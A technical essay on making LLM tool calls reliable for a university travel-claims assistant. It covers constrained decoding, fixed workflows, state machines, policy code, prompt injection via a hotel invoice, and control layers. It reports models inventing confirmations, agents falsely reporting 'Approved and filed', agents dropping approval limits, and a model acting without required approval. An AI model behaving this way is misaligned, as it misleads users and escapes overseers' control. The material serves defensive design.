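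The thread *Custom GPT actions intermittently fail to dispatch* opens with a developer's report that their GPTs sometimes replied that Actions were unavailable in the session, while the server log showed no request. Minutes earlier, the same GPTs had made the same calls successfully. The "Test" button in the GPT editor also failed. That button sends the request without involving the model, so its failure points to the platform. GPTs with several Actions failed more often than those with one.

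Another developer in the thread reported that the GPT fetched data and used it to answer the first question, but no longer had access to it by the second question and had to fetch it again. The developer worked around this by having the GPT write everything it received into the conversation, but it summarized large results and lost the details. OpenAI support passed these reports on to the company's team without confirming a cause. A third thread, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), links the same symptom to the rollout of GPT-5.6.

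In *Custom GPT OAuth stuck*, a thread about sign-in problems, a reply on OpenAI's behalf said the company was investigating two behaviours that users had reported. In the first, the model stops using fetched data after the next turn or "fills in" an answer. In the second, replies look simulated while the developer's server shows no matching request. The reply asked for examples and advised using a result immediately in the next message. It did not name a cause or announce a fix for either behaviour.

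An invented result is the most dangerous of the four for the travel-claims assistant, because "your claim has been filed" reads the same whether or not submitClaim has run. The claim reference helps a little, because a lecturer can look up C-2041 on the expenses page and will not find it if it was invented.

Developers on the API can do more, because their code runs between the model and the user. It can check for a successful submitClaim result before it displays any confirmation, or write the confirmation itself. It can also keep every result in the input throughout the conversation. OpenAI's API can require the model to call at least one function, force a call to a particular one, or rule out calls. The last setting is much stronger than a written ban on tool calls, which models often broke in McCauley and colleagues' tests. The drawback of forcing a call to submitClaim is that the model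 will put something in the receipt number field even if the lecturer has not given a number.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents errors of layout in a call's arguments, such as a missing field or the word "lots" where the function expects a number. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Without constraints, software picks the next token from the whole list. With them, it first sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero, then divides the rest by their sum so that they add up to one again. If *p(t)* is the original probability of token *t* and *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens, then

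p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the schema permits *t*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the university adds a *decision* field, in which the model gives a first opinion on unusual claims. The schema permits three values: approve, refer and reject. For one claim, an unconstrained model would write "need more information" half the time. Treating each answer as a single token, *Z* is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50, and the probabilities change like this:

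| Answer | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Need more information | 0.50 | 0 |
| Approve | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Refer | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Reject | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The output is now always valid, but 60 per cent of the time it is "approve", even though the model's most likely answer for this claim was that it lacked information. If more information was necessary, all three permitted values are wrong. The program that reads the field cannot detect this, because all three are valid. The university can fix this particular fault by adding "need more information" to the schema.

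Longer answers create a subtler distortion, because the software considers only one token at a time. Suppose the model starts with "approve" 90 per cent of the time, and in 99 per cent of those cases would continue "once the receipt arrives". The other 10 per cent of the time, it starts with "refer" and usually stops there. If the schema permits "approve" but forbids the continuation, the constrained model outputs plain "approve" 90 per cent of the time, although without the constraint it would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Researchers have proposed methods that weigh whole answers instead, but these are only approximate because, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax*, doing this exactly is intractable.

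OpenAI added constrained decoding to its API in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), training alone got a new version of GPT-4o to match complex schemas 93 per cent of the time in the company's own tests, and constrained decoding raised that to 100 per cent. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40 per cent. The software converts the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences are valid, and uses it after every token to determine which tokens may come next. The conversion slows the first request with a new schema, typically by less than 10 seconds but by up to a minute for complex schemas, which matters for applications with a short timeout.

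The guarantee has exceptions. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, lists safety refusals and replies cut off by the length limit. The constrained-decoding software behind the guarantee also doesn't support every kind of constraint. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six such systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, on 10,000 schemas from real applications and found considerable room for improvement in the kinds of constraint they cover. OpenAI supports only part of the schema language.

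For tool calls, developers turn on schema enforcement with a setting called strict mode. If they omit the setting, the result depends on which of OpenAI's two interfaces they use. The newer Responses API tries to convert the schema to strict form and falls back to best-effort output if it cannot. The older Chat Completions API stays on best effort. Developers who rely on enforcement should therefore set strict mode explicitly, so that the API rejects an unsuitable schema instead of silently dropping the constraint.

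Strict mode also requires the schema to mark every field as required, which can lead the model to invent values. If *receiptNumber* must be a string, the model has to write one even when the lecturer never mentioned a receipt, and a plausible "R-119" would satisfy the schema. OpenAI's solution is to permit *null* for a missing value. Even without this, submitClaim would reject an invented number unless it happened to match another of the lecturer's receipts.

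OpenAI documents strict mode for the API but not for Actions, so a function behind an Action should check the structure of its input itself. It should do this anyway, because programs unrelated to the model can also send requests to a public web address.

### How accurately models call functions

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public benchmark that measures whether a model picks the right function and writes the right values. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of data formats for AI agents, describes how a program compares the structure of each predicted call with a reference answer, without a second model as judge. The tasks include choosing among several functions, making several calls at once and handling conversations over many turns. In some tasks, the model should not make a call because no function suits the request or the user has left out a necessary value.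 A lecturer who asks to claim for a hotel without giving a receipt number has also left out a necessary value.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) used 309 tasks from the current version and counted a task as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments. It gave no partial credit.

Models still make many errors on the full benchmark. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, which collects results from elsewhere, listed 56 model variants in late October 2026, with overall scores from 7.2 to 77.5 per cent. The top entry dates from April and has no recorded evaluator, so the top score is a rough guide and doesn't account for models released since.

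A model that scores 77.5 per cent would not necessarily get one travel claim in four wrong, because the overall score combines several kinds of task. Agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40 per cent of the weight, conversations over many turns 30 per cent, and shorter requests and cases where no function applies the other 30 per cent. A model with full marks on that last part would need only about 68 per cent on the rest to reach 77.5. In early results reported for the benchmark, leading models handled one-off requests well but had trouble when they had to remember context or manage long conversations. An assistant with two functions and a handful of arguments has a task closer to the one-off requests, but the task becomes harder if a lecturer changes the amount three messages later.

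### Whether fixed formats reduce accuracy

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether constrained decoding makes the content of a model's answers worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues at the company Appier compared free text with increasingly strict formats and concluded that strict formats may hinder reasoning tasks but can help with classification. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis cases, when it had to answer in JSON, the data format that most tool calls use. The researchers suspected that restricting the possible answers left less room for error.

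In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the negative half of that result on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding. The blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* sums up Kurt's objections as poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a second model to extract answers. Its writer found the rebuttal compelling for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only model the rebuttal examined, but did not think it settled the matter.

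Requiring JSON can make a model's answers worse in two ways, because the request changes the prompt and the constraint changes the choice of tokens. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by giving models the same prompt with and without the constraint, on mathematics, science and logic problems. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could reason freely before formatting its answer.

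Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. When the software enforced JSON, the changes in their scores ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 7.6. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, so a result for one format may not hold for another.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes the loss of accuracy mainly to enforcing JSON, not to asking for it. In its tests of three models, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Without the Llama result, the losses from enforcement are close to those that Lee and colleagues measured. For Qwen3-8B, which both works tested, Lee and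 colleagues' averages imply a loss of about 2 points. The two works disagree about the main cause largely because they tested different models.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that a suitable constraint cannot reduce accuracy at all. Their proof follows from the formula for masking. Hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let *Y* be the correct answer, made up of *T* tokens. Each step divides the probability of the correct token by that step's *Z*, so

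P_constrained(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No *Z* is greater than one, so the correct answer cannot become less likely. The proof holds only if the schema permits the correct answer. In the *decision* field example, the probability of a correct "refer" rises from 0.15 to 0.30, but that of a correct "need more information" falls from 0.50 to zero because the schema excludes it.

Their experiments on eleven open models are consistent with the proof. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output. On a task of joining the last letters of names, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 69.4 to 72.4 per cent when the model reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to its final answer. The two findings are compatible because most of the losses Lee and colleagues found came from models that had to reason inside the format.

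The scoring differs too. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if a program could not extract it, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted output. A constraint can therefore raise scores just by improving the formatting under the first method, but not under the second.

A university has to distinguish between kinds of wrong answer, which neither method does. Suppose the correct answer was "refer" in the earlier example, where the model was most likely to write "approve once the receipt arrives". The constraint raises the chance of a correct answer from 9 to 10 per cent, as the proof requires, but it also raises the chance of a plain "approve" from under 1 per cent to 90. Without the constraint, the program would have rejected the malformed answer and someone would have looked at the claim. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises the same concern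 about small models (fewer than three billion parameters), because the schema can take up a large part of their limited capacity. It focuses more on wrong answers that fit the schema than on output that fails to parse.

Strict mode is still fine for submitClaim, whose two arguments involve hardly any reasoning. Constraining the *decision* field is riskier. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that a schema could include a field for the model's reasoning, separate from the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then applying the constraint. Customers of a hosted model may not be able to install such a method, but they can get much the same effect by choosing a model that reasons before it answers, or by making a second call that only converts a finished answer into JSON.

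*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends comparing constrained and unconstrained accuracy on the model the developer intends to use. For the university, that means running a few hundred past claims through the assistant twice, once with strict mode and once without, and counting wrong approvals separately from output the program could not read.

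## Deciding the order of steps

A travel claim goes through several steps, and either the model or ordinary code determines which comes next. Code makes the order reliable, whereas the model may skip the approval step. But to use code, a programmer has to write the order in advance and foresee the cases the code must handle.

### Four ways to choose the next step

In step-by-step planning, the model chooses the next step after each result, in the usual loop of model calls and tool calls. Researchers often call this pattern ReAct, after a method from 2022. Custom GPTs work this way because ChatGPT runs the loop. The model can respond to surprises, for example by asking for a missing receipt, but it may handle two identical claims in different steps.

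In plan-first designs, the model writes the whole list of steps before any tool runs, and code then carries it out. Software or a person can therefore inspect the plan first. But as Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, the plan is still model output. It may therefore lack a step, and it can't take account of later results unless the orchestration code prompts the model for a new plan.

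A planner function looks up how far a claim has got and returns the next permitted step. The model still talks to the lecturer and makes the function calls. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code runs the steps and calls the model only for bounded subtasks, such as deciding whether a receipt is for a hotel or a meal.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next step | What code can guarantee | Main weakness |
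|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step planning | The model, after every result | Only what each function checks | The route varies |
| Plan-first | The model, once | Only what code checks in the plan and in each function | The plan may be wrong or out of date |
| Planner function | Code, if the model asks | No claim skips a step | The model may stop asking |
| Fixed workflow | Code | Steps run in order once the workflow starts | Unforeseen cases need a person |

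*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) uses a fixed workflow to assign customs codes. It summarises the usual argument for such designs, which is that a fixed workflow varies less, is easier to debug and controls costs more tightly if the stages are stable and known in advance.

### The travel claim as a state machine

A state machine is a list of the states something can be in, with rules for moving between them. The university can define four states for a claim and store each claim's current state in a database. The expenses page creates the claim as "received", and only the university's functions can change the state after that.

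| Current state | Condition for moving on | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The store holds a receipt for this employee | Receipt checked |
| Receipt checked | The amount is £500 or less, or a manager has approved it | Approved |
| Approved | The finance system has accepted the claim | Submitted |
| Submitted | None | None |

planClaim now becomes a short planner function, and submitClaim checks the state before it does anything else:

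```
planClaim(claimNumber):
    state = the claim's state in the database
    if state is "received":         return "call checkReceipt"
    if state is "receipt checked":  return "call checkApproval"
    if state is "approved":         return "call submitClaim"
    return "nothing left to do"
```

submitClaim(claimNumber):
    if the claim's state is not "approved":
        return "refused: " + planClaim(claimNumber)
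    file the claim
    set its state to "submitted"
    return "filed"
```

If the model calls submitClaim as soon as the lecturer mentions the £640 hotel, it receives "refused: call checkReceipt", which names the operation to call next. A model that uses each of the three operations at most once can produce 16 sequences, including no calls at all. Only one of them results in a submitted claim, and in that one the model checks the receipt, then checks the approval, then submits.

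Any change to a claim's amount or receipt should return the claim to "received". Suppose a lecturer enters £480, which doesn't need a manager's approval, and corrects it to £640 after the claim has reached "approved". If the state stayed the same, submitClaim would file £640 without the manager's approval it needs.

The state machine cannot make the model call planClaim, and it cannot influence what the model writes to the lecturer, so the model can falsely report that a step is done. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a false report of this kind in a simulated contract negotiation. One agent reported "Approved and filed", but the agent leading its team found no approval record where it should have been.

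The stored state makes abandoned claims easy to find. A nightly program can list claims that have stayed in one state for more than three days and email the lecturers concerned. This works even if the claims never appear in the model's output again.

### Fixed workflow code

A fixed workflow removes the dependence on the model's next call. The expenses page can start this program when the lecturer presses "claim":

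```
processClaim(claimNumber):
    receipt = findReceipt(claimNumber)
    if there is no receipt:
        email the lecturer "receipt needed" and stop
    category = model("hotel, travel, meal or unsure?", receipt)
    if category is not "hotel", "travel" or "meal":
        pass the claim to the finance office and stop
    if the amount is over 500:
        askManager(claimNumber)
        wait for the manager's decision
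        if the manager refuses:
            email the lecturer and stop
    file the claim under this category
    email the lecturer "claim filed"
```

The model makes one decision here, and its worst mistake is to put a meal under "hotel". It cannot skip the manager or send a false confirmation, because code controls both steps. But the program can handle only the cases its author thought of, so a lecturer who wants to split a hotel bill between two research grants will have to go to the finance office.

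A custom GPT can start such a workflow through a single Action and leave the slow steps to run in the background, but the model could still fail to make that call. Merging steps at least reduces the number of choices the model has to make. In a retail example, Qiu and colleagues combined several operations into larger ones and cut tool calls from 11 to 2.

### Recovering from a crash

The manager's decision may take a week, and ordinary serverless functions cannot run that long. The server may also crash between two steps. If the program then restarted from the beginning, it would repeat the model call and ask the manager again.

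Durable execution solves this with a log in permanent storage. An engine runs the workflow and adds an entry whenever a step finishes. Temporal and Microsoft's Durable Functions are two products that work this way. For the £640 claim, the log might contain:

1. findReceipt returned R-118.
2. The model returned "hotel".
3. askManager sent its request.

If the server crashes at this point, the engine starts processClaim again from the first line on another machine. When the code reaches findReceipt, the engine returns R-118 from the log instead of running the function again. It does the same for the model call and the request to the manager, so the program reaches the line where it waits with the same values as before the crash. The engine can handle the week's wait the same way, by stopping the program completely and replaying the log when the decision arrives.

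Replay works only if the code takes the same branches each time. The test "amount over 500" always gives the same result for the same claim, but a second model call may return a different one. If the engine called the model again and received "unsure", the code would pass the claim to the finance office while the manager was still considering it. The engine therefore has to store each model output and reuse it when it replays the code.

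A model can give different outputs for the same task even when its temperature, which controls how randomly software picks each word, is set to zero. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested an assistant for electricity-grid operators by running every task five times at temperature zero. One task asked for the three most recent notifications. The model requested the right number in four runs and left the system's default number in place in the other.

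If the server crashes after the finance system files the claim but before the engine logs the filing, the engine will run the step again, so the filing still has to be idempotent. Programmers also have to be careful when they change the workflow while claims are waiting, because an old log may not match the new code. They can avoid a mismatch by letting those claims finish under the old version.

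Many workflows have no such protection. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting online services. Their builders often handled unreliable model output by processing it locally or changing the error settings of individual steps, without a systematic way to recover from model failures.

### Blueprints for travel planning and software faults

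Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba tested fixed workflows on TravelPlanner, a benchmark where a system must produce an itinerary that meets explicit requests, such as a budget, and follows commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. An expert first writes the procedure as a program, the "blueprint", which calls the model for tasks such as choosing among the permitted restaurants.

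With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.56 per cent of the blueprint's itineraries satisfied every constraint, compared with 18.00 per cent for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, and 10.40 per cent for a step-by-step ReAct agent. The blueprint took 10.2 steps on average, against 14.0 for the ReAct agent.

These results may overstate the benefit. The paper reports 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 tasks, against 275 for ATLAS. But it also reports that only 54.44 per cent of the blueprint's plans met all the commonsense rules, which would mean that more than 450 plans in 1,000 broke at least one. The blueprint's three whole-plan pass rates also equal 64, 98 and 70 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, and no average of three 1,000-task runs would round to those figures. The blueprint may therefore have been tested on different tasks from its rivals.

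Another possible explanation for the gap is that the blueprint contained more rules. To test this, Qiu and colleagues put all of its rules into the other systems' prompts and compared those systems with the blueprint on 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.2 and ATLAS, the best of the others, scored 24.5. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a rule in text is weaker than the same rule in code. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, though, because the paper defines the score as the average share of constraints satisfied, and in the main results that share is much higher, at about 71 for the blueprint and 64 for ATLAS.

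The blueprint had more violations of explicit requests than ATLAS (336 against 265) because its checks focused on the commonsense rules, with fewer covering the user's own limits.

A more concrete example is a workflow that Alibaba uses in production to diagnose Java programs that have run out of memory. The procedure includes copying the program's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the program, so engineers first have to take the server out of service. About six times a quarter, the memory was copied while the server was still handling customers. The number fell to zero after the developers added a check that stops the workflow in that situation. A second workflow, for crashes in an Android app, reduced false reports from about 30 to 8 per cent, partly by sending a crash to an engineer when code could not match it to a source file. Qiu and colleagues present these as internal operating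 figures, not results of controlled experiments, but the Java check directly blocks the action it is meant to prevent.

The workflows were short. One for staff leave requests, a task much like travel claims, took 87 lines of code. People wrote 53 workflows with AI assistance, and more than 90 per cent passed a basic test within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which the rules' owner had to reconcile before anyone could write the program.

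### A step budget in a grid control room

Mylonas and colleagues let the language model choose the next step, within limits. Their assistant answers questions from operators of the Greek transmission network by calling a digital twin, a software model of the network that uses real measurements. Each output from the language model must be either a request to use a tool or a final answer. If code cannot parse the output as either, the operator receives a fixed error response.

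Code then checks that the tool is on a list of nine, that its arguments fit the schema, and that the request does not repeat an earlier one. Three tools have side effects and need an operator's approval. Otherwise the code runs the tool, gives the model a summary of the result and lets it choose again. After five steps, the code forces a final answer.

The model must refer to each numerical result by a label such as F1, and code inserts the value with its unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, code withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results instead. With a wrapper on an API, the university could apply the same rule to "filed", showing a claim's status only when code has read it from the database. The model could still imply elsewhere in its answer that the claim had been filed.

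The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including malformed requests, faulty data and attacks, and ran each five times with the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo. The assistant completed 93.7 per cent of the runs. In all 590, it used only listed tools, stayed within five steps, took no action with side effects without approval and showed only numbers that code had inserted. The assistant followed the same four rules in 1,416 further runs with four models, with success rates ranging from 89.8 to 94.1 per cent.

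Without the control layer, Mistral-Nemo carried out the side effect in all 45 runs that required approval. When the researchers removed only the step limit, it made as many as 14 calls in one run. But a step limit can cut off legitimate work. With a limit of three steps, the assistant completed 19 of 24 runs that needed several tools, compared with 21 when the limit was five or eight.

The four rules do not ensure that the model selects the right data or arguments. In 11 of the 310 runs with ordinary questions, it selected the wrong ones, for example solar output instead of wind. The answer then contained a real measurement of the wrong quantity. Operators could notice this because each number appeared with its label and source.

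Mylonas and colleagues also replaced the model with a rule-based router, which matches words in the request to a tool. It followed all four rules but completed only 77.4 per cent of the ordinary tasks, against 92.5 per cent for the model. Most of its failures were on the twelve multi-step tasks, which it could not do because it could choose only one action. These failures are weak evidence against fixed workflows, since all twelve tasks used the same sequence of two tools, which a programmer could have written in advance. The router also confused wind and solar requests, which is better evidence that a model helps by handling the many ways people phrase a question.

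Software played the operator and approved the proposals, so the tests do not measure whether people would have noticed a bad one. The researchers also assumed that the control layer had no faults and that no attacker could change it.

### Several agents instead of one

Some developers divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools. A university might have one agent read receipts, another handle approvals and a third coordinate the other two. Each handover adds a chance that the next step will receive the wrong information or none.

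In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems. They collected 1,642 records of runs and found failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent. They sorted the causes into 14 types under three headings: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misunderstandings between agents, and missing or inadequate checks of the result. Later works often quote percentages for these types, but *Maat* (2026), a proposal for code that checks each handover, omits them because they changed between revisions of the 2025 paper.

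Redesigning the agents' roles and organisation brought gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, so the model was not the only cause of failure. Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone will not solve the problem, but the models they tested are now old.

Shekkizhar and colleagues, most of whom work at Salesforce, analysed more than 2,500 runs with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The agents in these runs worked for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files. No agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim unless the surrounding system forced it to. Agents also dropped spending limits and approval requirements when they passed on a task, and sometimes acted on approvals that had expired.

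Shekkizhar and colleagues do not estimate how often each failure occurs, and they relied partly on automated labelling. But the university will face the situation they studied if lecturers start sending personal agents to file claims. A personal agent might wrongly report that a manager has approved £640, and the university's agent might accept this. Even then, submitClaim would refuse the claim, because it looks up the approval itself.

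Using several agents doesn't reliably improve results either. *PACE* (2026) compared multi-agent systems with single models in 318 pairs of results from five studies. In 53 of these pairs, the multi-agent system beat a single model's one attempt but lost its advantage when the single model could make several. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) did find a small advantage in a similar comparison. Using up to about 20 times the computation of one ordinary attempt, two multi-agent methods reached 70.0 and 71.4 per cent accuracy, while repeated attempts by a single model reached 68.7 per cent.

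Who designs the system seems to matter more. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), repeated attempts by GPT-5 alone reached 57.0 per cent accuracy. Only two automatically designed systems improved on this significantly, by 4.3 and 6.0 points, at roughly twice the cost. A system that experts designed for the tasks reached 96.5 per cent at about the same cost as GPT-5 alone.

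### Flexible planning and better models

Fixed workflows cover only the cases their designers foresaw. Supporters of flexible planning can also argue that models are improving quickly, so a procedure that helped last year's model may hold back this year's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how loosely structured tools such as Claude Code and Codex get more out of increasingly powerful models. It also observes that in many settings succeeding on every repeated trial matters more than succeeding once, and that small error rates compound over many steps.

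The evidence so far is mixed on whether stronger models benefit less from fixed structure, as they should if it only makes up for a model's weakness. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, the expert design raised GPT-5's accuracy by 39.5 points and the weaker GPT-OSS's by 10.0. It did not help GPT-4o, which kept making errors in calculation and retrieval. Stronger models gained more because they could carry out each step properly. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the blueprint's lead over the best alternative was 17.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4 but only 5.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also did well with ATLAS. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

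Flexible planning has a stronger case when nobody knows the steps in advance, and Qiu and colleagues themselves recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems. In their simulated science experiments, however, the blueprint solved 56.7 per cent of 30 tasks and a ReAct agent solved 43.3 per cent. Both failed on tasks that required discovery, such as working out patterns of inheritance.

Travel claims are different, because the university decides the steps. It requires a manager's approval for claims above £500 because the manager is responsible for the budget, and it would require the same of a human assistant who never made mistakes. A better model may make it unnecessary to classify receipts in a separate step or to break a long task into small pieces, but it does not give the university a reason to drop the approval.

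Better models may also make fixed workflows easier to write. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes the workflow code once, software tests it, and the program then runs without further planning by the model. In the paper's tests, this used fewer tokens than calling a model directly once there were about 17 transactions, and 57 times fewer at 1,000. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes a more flexible design. Ordinary code controls the order of steps, but a model's judgement can trigger further functions, each with its own code and model calls, so the full sequence is settled only as the program runs.

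*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method in which agents first explore a task, and the sequences of steps that prove reliable are then turned into fixed code. It estimates that an agent-led run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a mostly fixed workflow with a few model calls uses 1,000 to 5,000, and a fully fixed one uses none. The university could handle its exceptions this way. If a hotel bill is split between two grants, an agent could gather the documents and propose how to handle it, and the finance office would decide. If the office keeps approving the same steps, a programmer can add them to processClaim.

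## Permission rules enforced outside the model

The receipt check in submitClaim protects only one operation. An assistant that can also look up claims, change bookings and email hotels needs a rule for each operation, and someone has to make sure nothing can bypass them. Computer scientists worked out a standard design for this in the early 1970s, for machines that ran many people's programs at once.

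### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that decides whether each action may take effect. Every action must pass through it, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to check completely. An operating system works like this when a program opens a file. The program cannot reach the disk directly, so it sends a request to the operating system, which checks whether the file's permissions allow the user to open it.

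With tool calls, the model takes the place of the untrusted program. The check needs four inputs:

| Input | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The lecturer's staff number | The login |
| Operation | submitClaim | The tool call |
| Arguments | The number of the claim | The tool call |
| State | Receipt, amount, manager's approval | The university's database |

The code allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person's approval. It also returns a reason, so that the model can explain a refusal to the lecturer. The model controls only the operation and the arguments.

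Each of the three conditions requires some work outside the check itself. The university has to configure the finance system to accept claims only from submitClaim's account, so that every claim passes through the check. It also has to deny any account the assistant uses write access to the rule files, so that the model can't change the rules. This matters most for agents that can run code. The third condition is easy to meet for travel claims. A claim can be below, at or above the £500 limit, it may or may not have a receipt and an approval, and it may or may not belong to the person who is logged in. That makes 24 combinations, of which the rule should allow five, and a programmer can test them all in seconds, whereas nobody can test a written instruction this completely.

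### The claims rule as policy code

With two or three functions, programmers can write the rules inside each one. With dozens, they often move the rules to a separate file in a policy language, which the finance office can read and every function can use. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, is one example. Its ordinary numbers have no decimal places, so the university stores amounts in pence:

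```
permit (principal, action == Action::"submitClaim", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && resource.hasReceipt };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"submitClaim", resource)
when { resource.pence > 50000 && !resource.managerApproved };
```

Here *principal* is the person who is logged in and *resource* is the claim. The first rule permits people to submit their own claims if there is a receipt. The second forbids claims above £500 without a manager's approval. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a *forbid* rule always overrides a *permit* rule. So if a programmer forgets to write a rule for a new operation, it doesn't work, which is safer than leaving it open to everyone.

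The rule can still fail if its inputs are wrong. Suppose a lecturer has a hotel receipt for £840 and no approval, and the model writes £480 in the tool call. Cedar lets an application attach values from the request under the name *context*. If the second rule used `context.pence` and the programmer filled it from the tool call, Cedar would compare 48,000 with 50,000 and allow the claim. The lecturer would receive £360 too little, or the university would pay £840 without the manager's approval if the finance system pays the amount on the receipt.

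With `resource.pence`, the function reads 84,000 from the receipt record, and Cedar refuses the claim whatever amount the model wrote. The 24 tests would not reveal the difference between the two versions, because in a test the programmer supplies the correct amount. To find it, someone has to trace each value in the rule back to its source.

The amount in the receipt record is also a model's output if the expenses page uses a second model to read the total from a photograph. The rule is then only as reliable as that reading. The university could instead take the amount from its payment-card records or have someone in the finance office confirm it.

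Open Policy Agent, another widely used system, accepts any structured data and can return answers other than yes or no, so a rule can return "hold for approval" directly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have policy languages for their clouds. Rules written in them typically control which accounts can use which databases and functions. The university can use these rules to ensure that only submitClaim's account can write to the finance system, but they don't cover receipts or managers.

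Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that existing policy languages do not suit AI agents, because the permissions an agent needs change with each request and with what it finds as it works. This objection is reasonable for a general office assistant but matters little for travel claims, where the same rules apply to every request.

### Prompt injection and least privilege

Besides making mistakes, the model may follow instructions from someone other than the user. A hotel's invoice could contain a sentence telling AI assistants to do something the lecturer never requested. This is called prompt injection, and it is possible because the invoice enters the same sequence of text as the lecturer's request. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a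 database runs text from a web form as a command.

Developers can add software that tries to detect injected instructions, but it can also miss some. Willison regards a 99 per cent detection rate as a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the 1 per cent that gets through.

The principle of least privilege gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds. If the travel assistant had an operation for changing bank details, an injected instruction could redirect the lecturer's next payment. If it can only submit the logged-in lecturer's own claims, with amounts from the receipt record and payment to the account already on file, the worst an injected instruction can do through submitClaim is file a valid claim that the lecturer didn't want to file yet.

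The university can apply the same principle to data. An assistant that can read all staff members' claims and send email could send one person's records to another. This is another reason for the lookup function to return only the user's own claims.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) summarises a 2025 paper in which eleven researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations collected several designs of this kind. All of them restrict an agent's actions so that it cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider this worth the loss of flexibility, which is small for an assistant with one purpose.

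### Rules for agents: AgentSpec and Progent

General-purpose agents need more operations, and two research systems from 2025 check agents' tool calls against permission rules before the calls run. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. The last option guarantees little, because it returns the decision to the model.

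Wang and colleagues tested the system on 750 risky programming requests in 25 categories, using rules they had written from descriptions of the same risks. They report that it stopped more than 90 per cent of unsafe runs. By their counts, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The share rises above 90 per cent only when two categories are left out because the agent's code, on inspection, did not contain the fault in question. They also judged about one in six of the flagged programs to be harmless and let them run.

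In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Evaluating the rules took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for the programming agent's runs and about 10 for the robot's. Users would therefore notice a delay only when a rule requires waiting for a person or another model call.

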